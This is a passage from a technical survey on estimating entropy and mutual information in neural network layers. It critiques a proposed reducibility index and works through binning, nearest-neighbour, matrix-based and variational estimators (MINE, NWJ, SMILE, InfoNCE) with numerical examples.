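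A layer can count as reducible even when the output carries no information about it. Suppose a network always gives the same answer, and its two hidden layers have entropies of 3 and 2 bits. At ε = 0.7 the tolerance is 2.1 bits, which is more than the second layer's entropy, so that layer counts as reducible even though its mutual information with the output is zero. It adds nothing to Ω, but a user who reads the layer-by-layer classification would conclude that the output accounts for it.

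### Nearest-neighbour entropies take Ω outside its range

The calculations so far used discrete entropies, but the protocol uses a k-nearest-neighbour estimator of differential entropy. Differential entropy can be negative and depends on the scale of the activations, so Baladi's claim that Ω lies between 0 and 1 fails.

Doubling every activation raises the entropy by 1 bit, or ln 2 nats, per unit. StatProofBook proves the general rule for invertible matrices. For 768 activations, the increase is 768 ln 2, or about 532 nats. The estimated entropy rises by the same amount, because doubling the activations doubles every distance between neighbouring points.

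The effect on Ω can be calculated for a network with one hidden layer of 768 independent units, each spread evenly over the same range. The output is "yes" if the first unit is in the upper half of its range. The mutual information between the layer and the output is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at any scale.

| Range of each unit | Differential entropy of the layer | Ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −532 nats | −0.0013 |
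| 0 to 1 | 0 | Undefined |
| 0 to 1.0005 | 0.38 nats | 1.8 |
| 0 to 2 | 532 nats | 0.0013 at most |

Rescaling does not change what an observer can recover from the output. In the first row, the tolerance δ* is also negative, although Baladi defines it as positive. In the last row, Ω is 0.0013 only if ε is above about 0.9987, and is otherwise zero.

Many layers don't have a finite differential entropy at all. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* points out two common reasons:

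- A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for many inputs, so its activations are partly discrete.
- A layer with more units than an earlier layer cannot fill its own space. Many transformers expand a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 inside each multi-layer perceptron. The 3,072 activations then lie on a surface of at most 768 dimensions, and their differential entropy is minus infinity.

An estimator still returns a number in these cases. For the expanded layer, the estimate tends to keep falling as the observer adds data, because neighbouring points on the surface get closer together.

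The software example in the documentation combines the nearest-neighbour estimator with mutual information computed from 32 bins, so the numerator of Ω is a discrete quantity and the denominator is a differential one. Using the same binning scheme for every layer does not fix this mismatch, because the nearest-neighbour estimator does not use bins.

### What a coherent index would need

The numerator and denominator should use the same discretized hidden states, and the denominator should be the joint entropy of the path. If T is the full list of discretized hidden states, the index becomes I(T; y)/H(T). It lies between 0 and 1 when H(T) is positive, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. It needs no threshold. For the eight-input network, it is 1/3.

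The choice of bins matters because a discretized layer no longer determines the next one. Suppose a single unit takes the values 0 to 7 with equal probability, the next layer doubles it, and the output depends on whether the original value was odd or even. With bins of width 2, the first layer occupies four bins and has an entropy of 2 bits, while the second occupies eight and has an entropy of 3 bits. The first binned layer has no mutual information with the output and the second has 1 bit, so doubling the value appears to create information about the output. Setting the bin width as a fraction of each unit's spread would remove this artefact, but the result would still depend on the fraction.

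Goldfeld and colleagues found the same dependence in a small trained network with 4,096 inputs. Their estimates of the mutual information between the input and a binned hidden layer varied with the bin size, approaching ln 4,096 (about 8.3 nats) as the bins shrank. They conclude that binned estimates measure how tightly the network clusters its hidden states. An index that uses bins would therefore depend on the bin size, and reports of the index should state it.

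Even with the arithmetic repaired, the index still falls as the dataset grows, because it counts every difference between inputs as something the observer wants to recover. In the eight-input network, the output reveals all of the first bit and none of the second or third, so an Ω of 1/3 is too low for an observer who wants only the first bit and too high for one who wants only the second. The index should therefore be defined for a specific property of the input or the computation, and divided by the entropy of that property.

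Baladi suggests estimating Ω with either probing classifiers or mutual information estimators, but the first assume an observer with limited computing power and the second assume one with unlimited computing power, so they can give different values for the same network. Anyone reporting the index should specify what the observer sees, which predictors the observer can use and how much training data is available. Usable information would then replace mutual information in the numerator. For example, a value of 0.8 could mean that a linear classifier, given only the model's output probabilities and trained on 5,000 prompts, removes 80% of the uncertainty about whether a prompt was in French.

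## Estimating the entropy of a layer

Every entropy-based index requires the entropy of a layer, which an observer has to estimate from a finite recording. Several estimators work well for layers of a few units. For layers as wide as a language model's, they tend to return either the logarithm of the number of samples or a description of how the hidden states are arranged in space.

### Binning

Binning is the simplest method:

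1. Divide each unit's range into m equal bins. A layer of d units then has mᵈ cells.
2. Assign each recorded hidden state to its cell.
3. Treat the share of states in each occupied cell as a probability p and calculate −Σ p log p.

The entropy estimate cannot exceed d log m, the logarithm of the number of cells, or log N, the logarithm of the number of samples. In a wide layer, log N is the smaller limit. If 10,000 samples occupy 10,000 separate cells, each occupied cell has an estimated probability of 1/10,000 and the entropy estimate is ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, whatever the network does.

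Even with very coarse bins, almost every sample can fall in its own cell. Thirty independent units with two equally likely bins each have about 1.07 billion cells. Ten thousand samples form about 50 million pairs, so on average only 0.05 pairs share a cell. Goldfeld and colleagues saw this effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With only two bins per unit, the estimate was about 9.21 nats for every layer throughout training. When they binned each unit in the third layer separately, most of the units' entropies fell gradually during training.

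Bins that are too large make the entropy estimate too low. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* illustrates this with 512 points split equally among four classes. The estimate is log₂ 512 = 9 bits if every point has its own bin, 2 bits if each class has its own bin, and zero if all the points share one bin.

A binned estimate is still a Shannon entropy, because the cell that a hidden state falls in is a discrete variable. The estimate is reliable for that variable's entropy only when there are far more samples than cells that the network's hidden states can reach.

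### Nearest-neighbour distances

The Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator replaces bins with distances. ENTRO-PATH uses a method of this type for its layer entropies. Lombardi and Pant (2015), in *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator*, give the formula as

Ĥ = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + log c_d + (d/N) Σ log εᵢ

- εᵢ is the distance from hidden state i to its k-th nearest neighbour. Short distances mean that the states are crowded together, which lowers the entropy.
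- d is the number of units. It appears because the volume of a ball of radius ε is proportional to εᵈ.
- c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In one dimension the "ball" is an interval of length 2, so c₁ = 2.
- ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. For k = 1, −ψ(k) is about 0.577.

The formula works because the average logarithm of the probability inside such a ball is ψ(k) − ψ(N) for any distribution. If the density is constant inside the ball, that probability equals the density times the volume. Solving for the density at each point and averaging its negative logarithm gives the estimate.

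For example, with k = 1 and 10,000 activations spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average of log εᵢ is about −11.17. The estimate is therefore 9.21 + 0.58 + 0.69 − 11.17 = −0.69 nats, or −1 bit, which matches the exact differential entropy calculated in the first section.

The assumption of constant density fails in high dimensions because the nearest neighbour is no longer near. Suppose 10,000 states fill a cube evenly, with each unit ranging from 0 to 1. A smaller cube that contains one ten-thousandth of the volume has these sides:

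| Units | Side of the smaller cube |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 768 | 0.99 |

With 768 units, the "neighbourhood" of a state covers 99% of each unit's range, and there is no reason to expect a constant density over such a large region. Distances also become nearly equal. If 4,096 units have independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, two random states are about 90.5 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 states is only about 4% closer. The formula then multiplies any error by the number of units. If every distance is 1% too long, the estimate rises by 4,096 × ln 1.01, or about 41 nats.

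More data does little to reduce the estimator's bias when a layer has many units. Delattre and Fournier (2016) prove in *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator* that, for smooth densities, the bias shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of units. With more than three units, the bias outweighs the random error. Halving the bias takes 32 times as much data with 10 units and about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ times as much with 768.

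Statisticians have found partial corrections. Delattre and Fournier combine estimates from subsamples of different sizes so that the main bias terms cancel, but this multiplies the variance by about 35 in four dimensions and 109 in seven. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) uses a weighted average over several values of k for the same purpose. Lombardi and Pant fit a Gaussian curve around each point instead of assuming constant density. This reduces the error, especially when some units nearly determine others, but the error bound still grows with dimension in the same way.

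Identical hidden states break the estimator, because the distance between them is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A recording of a language model can easily contain identical states. Many models put the same start token before every text, and its hidden state is the same each time because it cannot depend on the words that follow.

Even when it is accurate, the estimator returns a differential entropy, not a layer entropy.

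### The dispute over compression

Binned estimates became controversial in 2017, when Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used them to explain why neural networks generalise to unseen examples. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) describes the experiment and the argument that followed.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network on all 4,096 strings of 12 bits, each with a yes-or-no label. Its hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units. The units used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the researchers divided that range into 30 bins. They plotted each layer's estimated mutual information with the input against its estimated mutual information with the label, a chart called the information plane. Information about the label rose first, in a "fitting" phase, and then information about the input fell during a longer "compression" phase. They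 argued that the network was discarding irrelevant detail and that this made it generalise.

In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units and 100 bins and found no compression phase. They attributed the original result to the flat ends of the tanh function. Suppose a tanh unit's weighted sums for two inputs are 1 and 1.5. Its activations are 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into different bins. If training doubles the sums to 2 and 3, the activations become 0.96 and 0.995, which share the top bin. The binned entropy falls, although later layers can still tell the two activations apart.

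Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators, one of them based on nearest neighbours, and again found no compression. Later work did not settle the disagreement. A table in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* lists six reports of compression, five of no compression and nine of mixed results.

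Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the tanh network almost always gives different inputs different hidden states, so the true mutual information between the input and the hidden states could not have changed. The binned estimates fell because hidden states of the same class moved closer together and began to share bins. The original experiment had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the hidden states rather than a loss of information.

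### Adding noise

To test this explanation, Goldfeld and colleagues trained and ran the network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation β in every hidden unit. Inputs whose hidden states are much closer together than β then become hard to distinguish, so the mutual information is finite and can fall. They estimated it in three steps:

1. Run every input and record the layer's values before it adds its own noise. The density of the noisy layer is approximately an average of Gaussian curves centred on these values. Calculate the differential entropy of that average by random sampling.
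2. Run each input many times with fresh noise and calculate the entropy for that input alone in the same way.
3. Subtract the average of the single-input entropies from the overall entropy.

The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the number of units. Even for the small network, whose widest hidden layer has 10 units, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats required 4 billion samples. In practice, the estimates stopped changing after 4 million.

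In the noisy tanh network, mutual information fell when the hidden states clustered and rose when they spread out. Constraining the weights to prevent tight clusters removed nearly all the compression, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. That network's error on test data began to grow late in training, while two of its layers were still compressing. Compression is therefore a doubtful explanation for generalisation. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* reviews the wider literature and finds the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

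The method measures true Shannon mutual information, but for the noisy network rather than the original one, and the value depends on β. A little noise barely affects performance. The digit-recognition network made 50 errors on its validation images without noise and 51 with β = 0.1, but 2,200 with β = 0.5.

An outside observer usually cannot inject noise into a running model, but can add it to the recorded hidden states and estimate the mutual information between the input and the noisy recording. This mutual information depends only on how far apart the hidden states are relative to the noise, so the noise level plays the same role as the bin width and needs reporting too.

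### Networks that merge inputs

Some networks lose information even without added noise. In a ReLU layer, all inputs that switch off every unit produce the same hidden state. If 1,000 of 10,000 equally likely inputs do this and the others remain distinct, the layer entropy falls from 9.21 to 8.52 nats. With continuous inputs, though, the mutual information is infinite if any unit varies continuously over some range of inputs.

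A network whose units can take only a few values also maps different inputs to the same state. Lorenzen and colleagues used such networks to re-examine the compression dispute. They limited each unit to 256 values (8 bits) during training, so later layers received only the rounded values. Counting how often each state occurs then gives the exact entropy over the dataset. Binning the activations of a trained network uses a similar count, but it ignores differences between activations that the network can still use.

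They trained each version of the original network 50 times:

- With tanh, compression appeared in the output layer and the last hidden layer. The other hidden layers stayed almost constant.
- With ReLU, it appeared in the output layer but in none of the hidden layers.

Compression can therefore be a real loss of information, but it depends on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues had argued. The same study also shows that binning can give impossible results. With 30 bins, later layers of an ordinary ReLU network appeared to contain more information about the label than earlier ones, which the data processing inequality rules out.

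Exact calculation gives a true Shannon entropy for the inputs in the dataset, but the result is usually uninformative in wide layers. For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues obtained varying values only when the network included a layer of two units, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer were over 95% accurate, but nearly all their layers had the maximum entropy.

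A language model that runs in bfloat16 is already quantized, since each unit has at most 65,536 possible values. But a layer of 4,096 units still has far more possible states than any dataset has texts, and researchers have proved that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states. The exact layer entropy for N different, equally likely prompts is therefore usually log N at every layer, and most recent work on language models uses "entropy" to mean a different quantity.

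### Diffusion spectral entropy and reconstruction entropy

In *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure the structure of a set of hidden states. They build a table of the probabilities of stepping from each state to every other, with higher probabilities for closer states. They calculate the table's eigenvalues, which indicate how slowly a random walk spreads through the data, and raise them to the power t to represent t steps of the walk. They then scale the results to add up to 1 and apply the entropy formula.

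Each fully separate cluster contributes an eigenvalue of 1, which stays at 1 for any number of steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 shrinks to 0.001 after ten steps. With enough steps, the estimate approaches the logarithm of the number of clusters. Ten tight clusters of digit images would give ln 10, or 2.3 nats, even if all 10,000 images had different hidden states, which would make the layer entropy 9.21 nats.

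Diffusion spectral entropy continues to vary in wide layers. In a simulation with 500 points in 2,048 dimensions, it kept rising as the data varied in more independent directions, while binned entropy stayed at log₂ 500, or 8.97 bits. Diffusion spectral entropy is not an estimate of Shannon entropy, and Liu, one of its creators, states in *A Novel Entropy and Mutual Information Measure for High Dimensional Data* that it was never meant to be an unbiased one. A high value does not mean that a network has learned anything useful. Liao and colleagues found that the measure rose during training even when a network was overfitting, and Liu explains that the labels in this test were random.

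Reconstruction entropy depends on a decoder. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, train a small network for each layer to reconstruct the previous layer's activations, then chain these networks together to turn any hidden state back into an input image. They calculate two quantities:

- The relative entropy compares a reconstructed image with the original, treating the brightness of the pixels as a probability distribution. It is zero if the two match.
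- The differential version takes each pixel's standard deviation σ across about 100 reconstructed images, calculates ½ ln(2πeσ²), and averages the result over all pixels. It falls when different inputs produce similar reconstructions.

Both apply entropy formulas to the reconstructed images, not to the layer itself. The differential version also treats each pixel as a separate Gaussian variable. In one test on deep, untrained networks, it fell to about −18 nats in those that lose their input quickly, which corresponds to a typical variation of four billionths in a pixel's value. Thurn and colleagues use this to predict, before training, whether a deep network can be trained, and the predictions agreed well with actual training results. A low value shows that these decoders could not recover the differences between images, but the hidden states may still have contained them.

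### Matrix-based entropy in language models

Recent measurements of "entropy" in language models mostly use the matrix-based version. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, put N hidden states in the rows of a matrix Z and calculate the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. They divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get shares pᵢ, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Each share is the fraction of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along one direction. Low entropy means that a few directions account for most of the total.

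The toy network from the first section shows how matrix-based entropy differs from Shannon entropy. Its four hidden states are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The shares are 0.957 and 0.043, so the matrix-based entropy is 0.25 bits, while the layer entropy is 1.5 bits. Multiplying unit b by 10 reduces the matrix-based entropy to 0.13 bits and leaves the layer entropy unchanged. Subtracting the average hidden state from the original four states, as *NerVE* (2026) does by using the covariance matrix, gives a matrix-based entropy of 0.37 bits.

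Skean and colleagues present an inequality in which the mutual information between input and hidden state is at most H(Z), and say that H(Z) can be read as matrix-based entropy. The toy network is a counterexample to that reading, because its mutual information of 1.5 bits exceeds its matrix-based entropy.

Skean and colleagues define "prompt entropy" using a matrix whose rows represent the tokens of a single prompt, and "dataset entropy" using one whose rows represent the average hidden states of many prompts. Prompt entropy comes from a single run of the network, so it cannot measure uncertainty about the input.

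In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. It stays high throughout BERT, which reads text in both directions, and varies less across the layers of Mamba, which is not a transformer. The researchers who measured this interpret the drop as the model filtering out detail.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop to a single token. In the middle layers of many models, the hidden state of the start token becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. They proved that one very large hidden state forces the matrix-based entropy down. For example, if 999 tokens have hidden states of length 1 and the start token has one of length 1,000, at least 99.9% of the total squared length lies along one direction. Their bound then limits the entropy to 0.015 nats, compared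 with a maximum of ln 1,000 (6.9 nats), even if the other 999 hidden states are all different.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause of the entropy drop in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's multi-layer perceptron adds to the start token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, compared with a fall to 0.02 bits in the unmodified model. They still describe the middle layers as discarding redundant information, but the theorem requires only that one token's activation be very large for the entropy to be low. Anyone reporting matrix-based entropy should therefore also report it with the start token excluded.

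In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured two newer models in October 2026. They kept the 30% of tokens where the model's next-token prediction was least certain, and averaged the hidden states in blocks.

| Model | Late layer with a high value | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.469 (layer 28) | 0.044 (layer 35) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.718 (layer 26) | 0.530 (layer 31) |

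In both models, the entropy falls after the earliest layers and rises again later. The Shannon entropy of a complete layer cannot rise from one layer to the next in a deterministic network, so these curves must reflect changes in geometry. The curves also vary between prompts, especially in the first and last layers. Keeping only the uncertain tokens reduced that variance by 36% to 48%.

The measure can still be useful. Goel and colleagues used it to choose which layers to pass to a small draft model, which proposes several tokens at a time for the large model to check. In Qwen3-4B, the large model accepted 1.6% to 2.2% more tokens on average with three layers chosen this way than with the standard three. The set with the lowest entropy consistently did worst.

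### Learned binary codes

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use a measure closer to Shannon entropy. They train a network to convert each hidden state into a list of on-off values and back, while keeping the entropy of the list low. They then add up the entropies of each value. On artificial data made from r independent coin tosses, the method correctly returned about r bits.

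They applied it to Llama 3.2-1B on 262,144 texts. At a given layer, the entropy of one token's hidden state increased with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off. Deeper layers had higher entropy, which is possible for a single token position, and levelled off after more text. When the prompt contained worked examples of a task, adding more lowered the entropy at the last token, which Cho and colleagues interpret as the model removing information that isn't needed for the task.

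Estimating the entropy by direct count over 262,144 texts cannot give more than 18 bits. Adding up the separate entropies of the on-off values can give more, but the sum equals the entropy of the whole list only if the values are independent. The training penalises correlations between pairs of values, which does not guarantee independence. For example, two fair coin tosses and a third value that records whether they differ are uncorrelated in pairs. Their separate entropies add up to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the code, and the code leaves out whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct.

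## How mutual information estimators work

Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), so an observer could combine three of the entropy estimates described above. The errors in the three estimates usually do not cancel, and in a wide layer each error can be larger than the answer. Most estimators therefore aim at a single ratio, which compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if the variables were independent:

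I(X;Y) = average of log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The average is over pairs that occur. In the toy network from the first section, the hidden state (1, 0) and the output 1 occur together with probability ½. Each has probability ½ on its own, so if they were independent, they would occur together with probability ¼. The ratio is therefore 2. The other pairs that occur also have a ratio of 2, so the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, as before.

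Each estimator below takes N matched pairs, such as a hidden state and a topic label for each text, and returns one estimate of their mutual information. The estimate is meaningful only if the true mutual information is finite and depends on the network. In a deterministic network, the mutual information between the input and the noiseless hidden state can be infinite, but an estimator will still return a finite value.

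### The Gaussian formula

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, their correlations determine the mutual information exactly. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation, ρ₁, is the first canonical correlation.
2. Find the next most strongly correlated pair of sums, using only sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Repeat until no correlation remains.
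3. Calculate I(X;Y) = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²).

Suppose the canonical correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, and the rest are zero. The first contributes −½ ln(1 − 0.81) = 0.83 nats and the second −½ ln(1 − 0.25) = 0.14 nats. The total mutual information is 0.97 nats, or 1.41 bits. A correlation of exactly 1 gives infinite mutual information, which is correct when one continuous variable determines another.

The method requires no training, only covariance matrices. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) call it the most efficient choice for Gaussian data, but note that real data are rarely Gaussian.

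On other data, the formula can underestimate or overestimate the mutual information. For example, if X and Y are single Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, their mutual information is 0.83 nats. Replacing Y with Y³ doesn't change the mutual information, because cubing is reversible, but it lowers the correlation to about 0.70, so the formula gives only 0.33 nats. When Abdelaleem and colleagues passed Gaussian data through random nonlinear networks, the formula overestimated the information, and the error grew as they included more canonical correlations.

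### Counting neighbours

In 2004, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, adapted the nearest-neighbour entropy estimator to pairs of variables. Their method, known as KSG, assumes no particular distribution:

1. For each pair (x, y), find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other pairs. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y.
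2. Count the points that are closer than this in X alone (nₓ) and in Y alone (n_y).
3. Calculate I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)], where ψ is the digamma function used in the entropy estimator.

Using the same distance in all three spaces makes the volume and distance terms of the three entropies cancel, which leaves only counts.

The counts measure how far the data depart from independence. Suppose N = 10,000 and k = 10, and a typical point has 100 neighbours within the chosen distance in X and 100 in Y, each 1% of the data. If the variables were independent, only 1% of 1% of the data, or one point, would be close in both. About ten are, so the ratio is about 10 and its logarithm is 2.3 nats. The exact formula gives 2.25 + 9.21 − 9.22 = 2.24 nats. If the variables were independent, finding ten such points would require a distance large enough for each group to hold about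 316 points, because 3.16% of 3.16% of 10,000 is ten.

Kraskov and colleagues also give a second version that measures the distance in each space separately. They prefer it in very high dimensions, where the joint distance tends to be much larger than the distance in either space. They conjectured that both versions average zero for independent variables and found this in their simulations, but could not prove it. Gao, Oh and Viswanath later proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) that KSG converges to the true value as the data grow.

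For any finite recording, the KSG estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is 6.96 nats in the example, because each point always has at least k − 1 others close to it in both spaces. Repeated hidden states cause a separate problem. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, warns that duplicates can bias KSG, although less than they bias nearest-neighbour entropy estimates. It suggests adding a little noise.

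The method needs no training, but it must compare distances between many points. Abdelaleem and colleagues needed about 500 seconds on ordinary processors to test several settings on up to 16,384 pairs of 500-dimensional vectors.

### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Variational estimators train a neural network, the critic, to score whether two samples belong together. Its training data contains matched pairs, such as a hidden state x and the label y of the same text, and shuffled pairs, which combine a hidden state with the label of a randomly chosen text. Shuffling removes any dependence between the hidden state and the label, so shuffled pairs follow the distribution p(x)p(y).

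Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan's bound turns the scores into an estimate. For any critic T,

I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over matched pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The proof uses the relative entropy between two distributions P and R, which is the average of log(P/R) over samples from P and is never negative. Here P is the distribution of matched pairs, and Q is the distribution of shuffled pairs.

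1. Use the critic to build a new distribution, R = Q × e^T / C. The constant C is the average of e^T over shuffled pairs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take the logarithm of P/R, which gives log(P/Q) − T + log C.
3. Average over matched pairs. The first term becomes the mutual information, so the relative entropy between P and R is I(X;Y) − average of T + log C.
4. This quantity cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least the average of T minus log C.

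The bound is exact when the critic T equals log(P/Q) plus any constant, where P/Q is the ratio at the start of this section.

The toy network shows how the bound depends on the critic. Only half of all shuffled pairs of hidden state and output can occur in the real network. A critic that scores every pair 0 gives a bound of 0 bits. A critic that scores possible pairs 2 and impossible pairs −2 averages 2 on matched pairs. On shuffled pairs, the average of e^T is (7.39 + 0.14)/2 = 3.76. The bound is 2 − ln 3.76 = 0.675 nats, or 0.97 bits, just below the true value of 1 bit.

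The critic's design affects how much compute the estimator needs. A joint critic takes x and y together and can model any interaction between them, but it has to run once for every pair it scores. A separable critic runs one network on x and another on y, then scores the pair by taking the dot product of the two output vectors. Scoring every combination of 128 hidden states and 128 labels takes 16,384 runs of a joint critic, but only 128 runs of each network in a separable one.

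### MINE, NWJ, SMILE and InfoNCE

Four common estimators apply the bound to batches, the small groups of samples used in each training step. They differ mainly in how they treat the shuffled pairs.

| Estimator | What it subtracts from the average score of matched pairs | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | log(average of e^T) | Biased upwards for a given critic, high variance |
| NWJ | average of e^(T − 1) | High variance, looser bound |
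| SMILE | log(average of e^T), with T limited to between −τ and τ | Can be too high or too low |
| InfoNCE | log(average of e^T), calculated separately for each x in the batch | Cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size |

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced MINE, which uses the bound directly. Each training step draws matched and shuffled pairs, calculates the bound and adjusts the critic to raise it. Belghazi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value with enough data and a suitable critic.

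With a finite batch, MINE tends to overestimate the bound because it takes the logarithm of an average. Suppose e^T is 90.1 for one shuffled pair in 100 and 0.1 for the rest, so the true average is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A batch of ten shuffled pairs misses the rare value 90% of the time. The batch average is then 0.1, its logarithm is −2.3, and the estimate is 2.3 nats too high. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The same problem biases the training steps. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average of e^T over many batches.

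NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces log C with C/e. Since log C is never greater than C/e, this gives a second, looser lower bound. A batch average of e^(T − 1) is an unbiased estimate of C/e, so for a fixed critic the NWJ estimate is a true lower bound on average, provided the observer calculates it on data that the critic was not trained on. In the toy example, the same critic gives 2 − 3.76/2.72 = 0.62 nats, or 0.89 bits, compared with 0.97 bits from the original bound. Adding a constant to every score changes NWJ but not the original bound, so the NWJ critic also has to learn the right overall level for its scores.

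NWJ remains unstable without the bias because its average depends on rare, very large values. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with a perfect critic, NWJ's variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n for n shuffled pairs. If the true mutual information I is 10 nats and n is 128, the standard deviation is at least 13 nats.

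Song and Ermon designed SMILE to reduce this variance by limiting the scores of shuffled pairs. With τ = 5, no pair can contribute more than e⁵, or about 148, to the average. Without this limit, a pair with a score of 10 would contribute e¹⁰, or about 22,026. Raising τ makes SMILE behave more like MINE, and lowering it reduces the variance but can increase the bias.

The SMILE estimate can exceed the true value, even though the L stands for "lower-bound". If X and Y are independent and a critic scores every pair 20, the first term is 20 and the second is capped at 5, so the estimate is 15 nats when the true value is zero. Training a critic to maximise SMILE would encourage such scores. Song and Ermon instead train it to classify pairs as matched or shuffled, and use the SMILE formula only to calculate the estimate.

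InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. In a batch of K matched pairs, the critic scores each xᵢ against all K values of y, including its true partner yᵢ. The estimate is the average over the batch of

log [e^T(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ, yⱼ))]

The ceiling follows from this formula. The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, and its other terms are positive, so the numerator divided by the sum is at most 1. Dividing the sum by K raises this maximum to K, so the logarithm cannot exceed log K, however good the critic is. For 128 samples, the ceiling is log₂ 128 = 7 bits, or 4.85 nats, which is the most information that picking the right partner from 128 candidates can provide.

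A result close to 7 bits therefore means only that the true value is probably about 7 bits or more. Raising the ceiling to 20 bits would take a batch of about a million pairs and a trillion scores. InfoNCE does have low variance, and Poole and colleagues prove that, on average, it is a lower bound on the true value. Training software usually leaves the factor 1/K out of the loss it reports, in which case the estimate is log K minus the loss.

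Poole and colleagues also combine InfoNCE and NWJ, using a setting α between 0 and 1. The ceiling becomes log(K/α), so with K = 128 and α = 0.01 it rises from 7 to 13.6 bits, but the variance also rises.

Training a critic is fairly quick. Abdelaleem and colleagues trained one on roughly 16,000 pairs of 784-pixel images in about 20 seconds, using graphics processors. Deciding when to stop is harder, because a critic that trains for too long starts to memorise its matched pairs.

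### Estimates when the noise is known

An observer who adds noise to recorded hidden states does not need a critic. The observer chose the noise, so p(y | x), the probability of the noisy recording y given the input x, has a known formula. Poole and colleagues use such formulas to bound the mutual information from both sides:

- For the lower bound, divide the probability of each yᵢ given its own input by its average probability given all K inputs in the batch, then average the logarithms.
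- For the upper bound, do the same but leave the recording's own input out of the average.

Like InfoNCE, the lower bound cannot exceed log K. If the hidden states are far apart compared with the noise, the lower bound reaches log K while the upper bound becomes very large, so the mutual information could lie anywhere in a wide range between them.

### Normalized estimates

Mutual information has no fixed maximum, which makes it hard to judge whether a value is large. In *NMINE*, Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki (2026) divide an estimate of I(X;Y) by an estimate of the differential entropy H(Y) to get a normalized score. They train three critics to compare the joint data, X alone and Y alone with uniform distributions over the observed ranges. Subtracting the results for X and Y from the joint result gives the estimate of I(X;Y), and the result for Y also gives the estimate of H(Y).

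Dividing by differential entropy gives the score the same flaw as Baladi's index, because rescaling Y changes the score but not the mutual information. Eerikinharju and colleagues explain that a sound score should use an entropy relative to a reference distribution, but their final formula uses differential entropy.

### Normalizing flows

Generative estimators model the distributions themselves, not just the ratio between them. The simplest approach is to fit separate models to X, Y and the pairs, then subtract the entropy of the pairs from the sum of the entropies of X and Y. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) explains that this can cause a large bias, because the model of the pairs usually implies different distributions for X and Y from those in the separate models.

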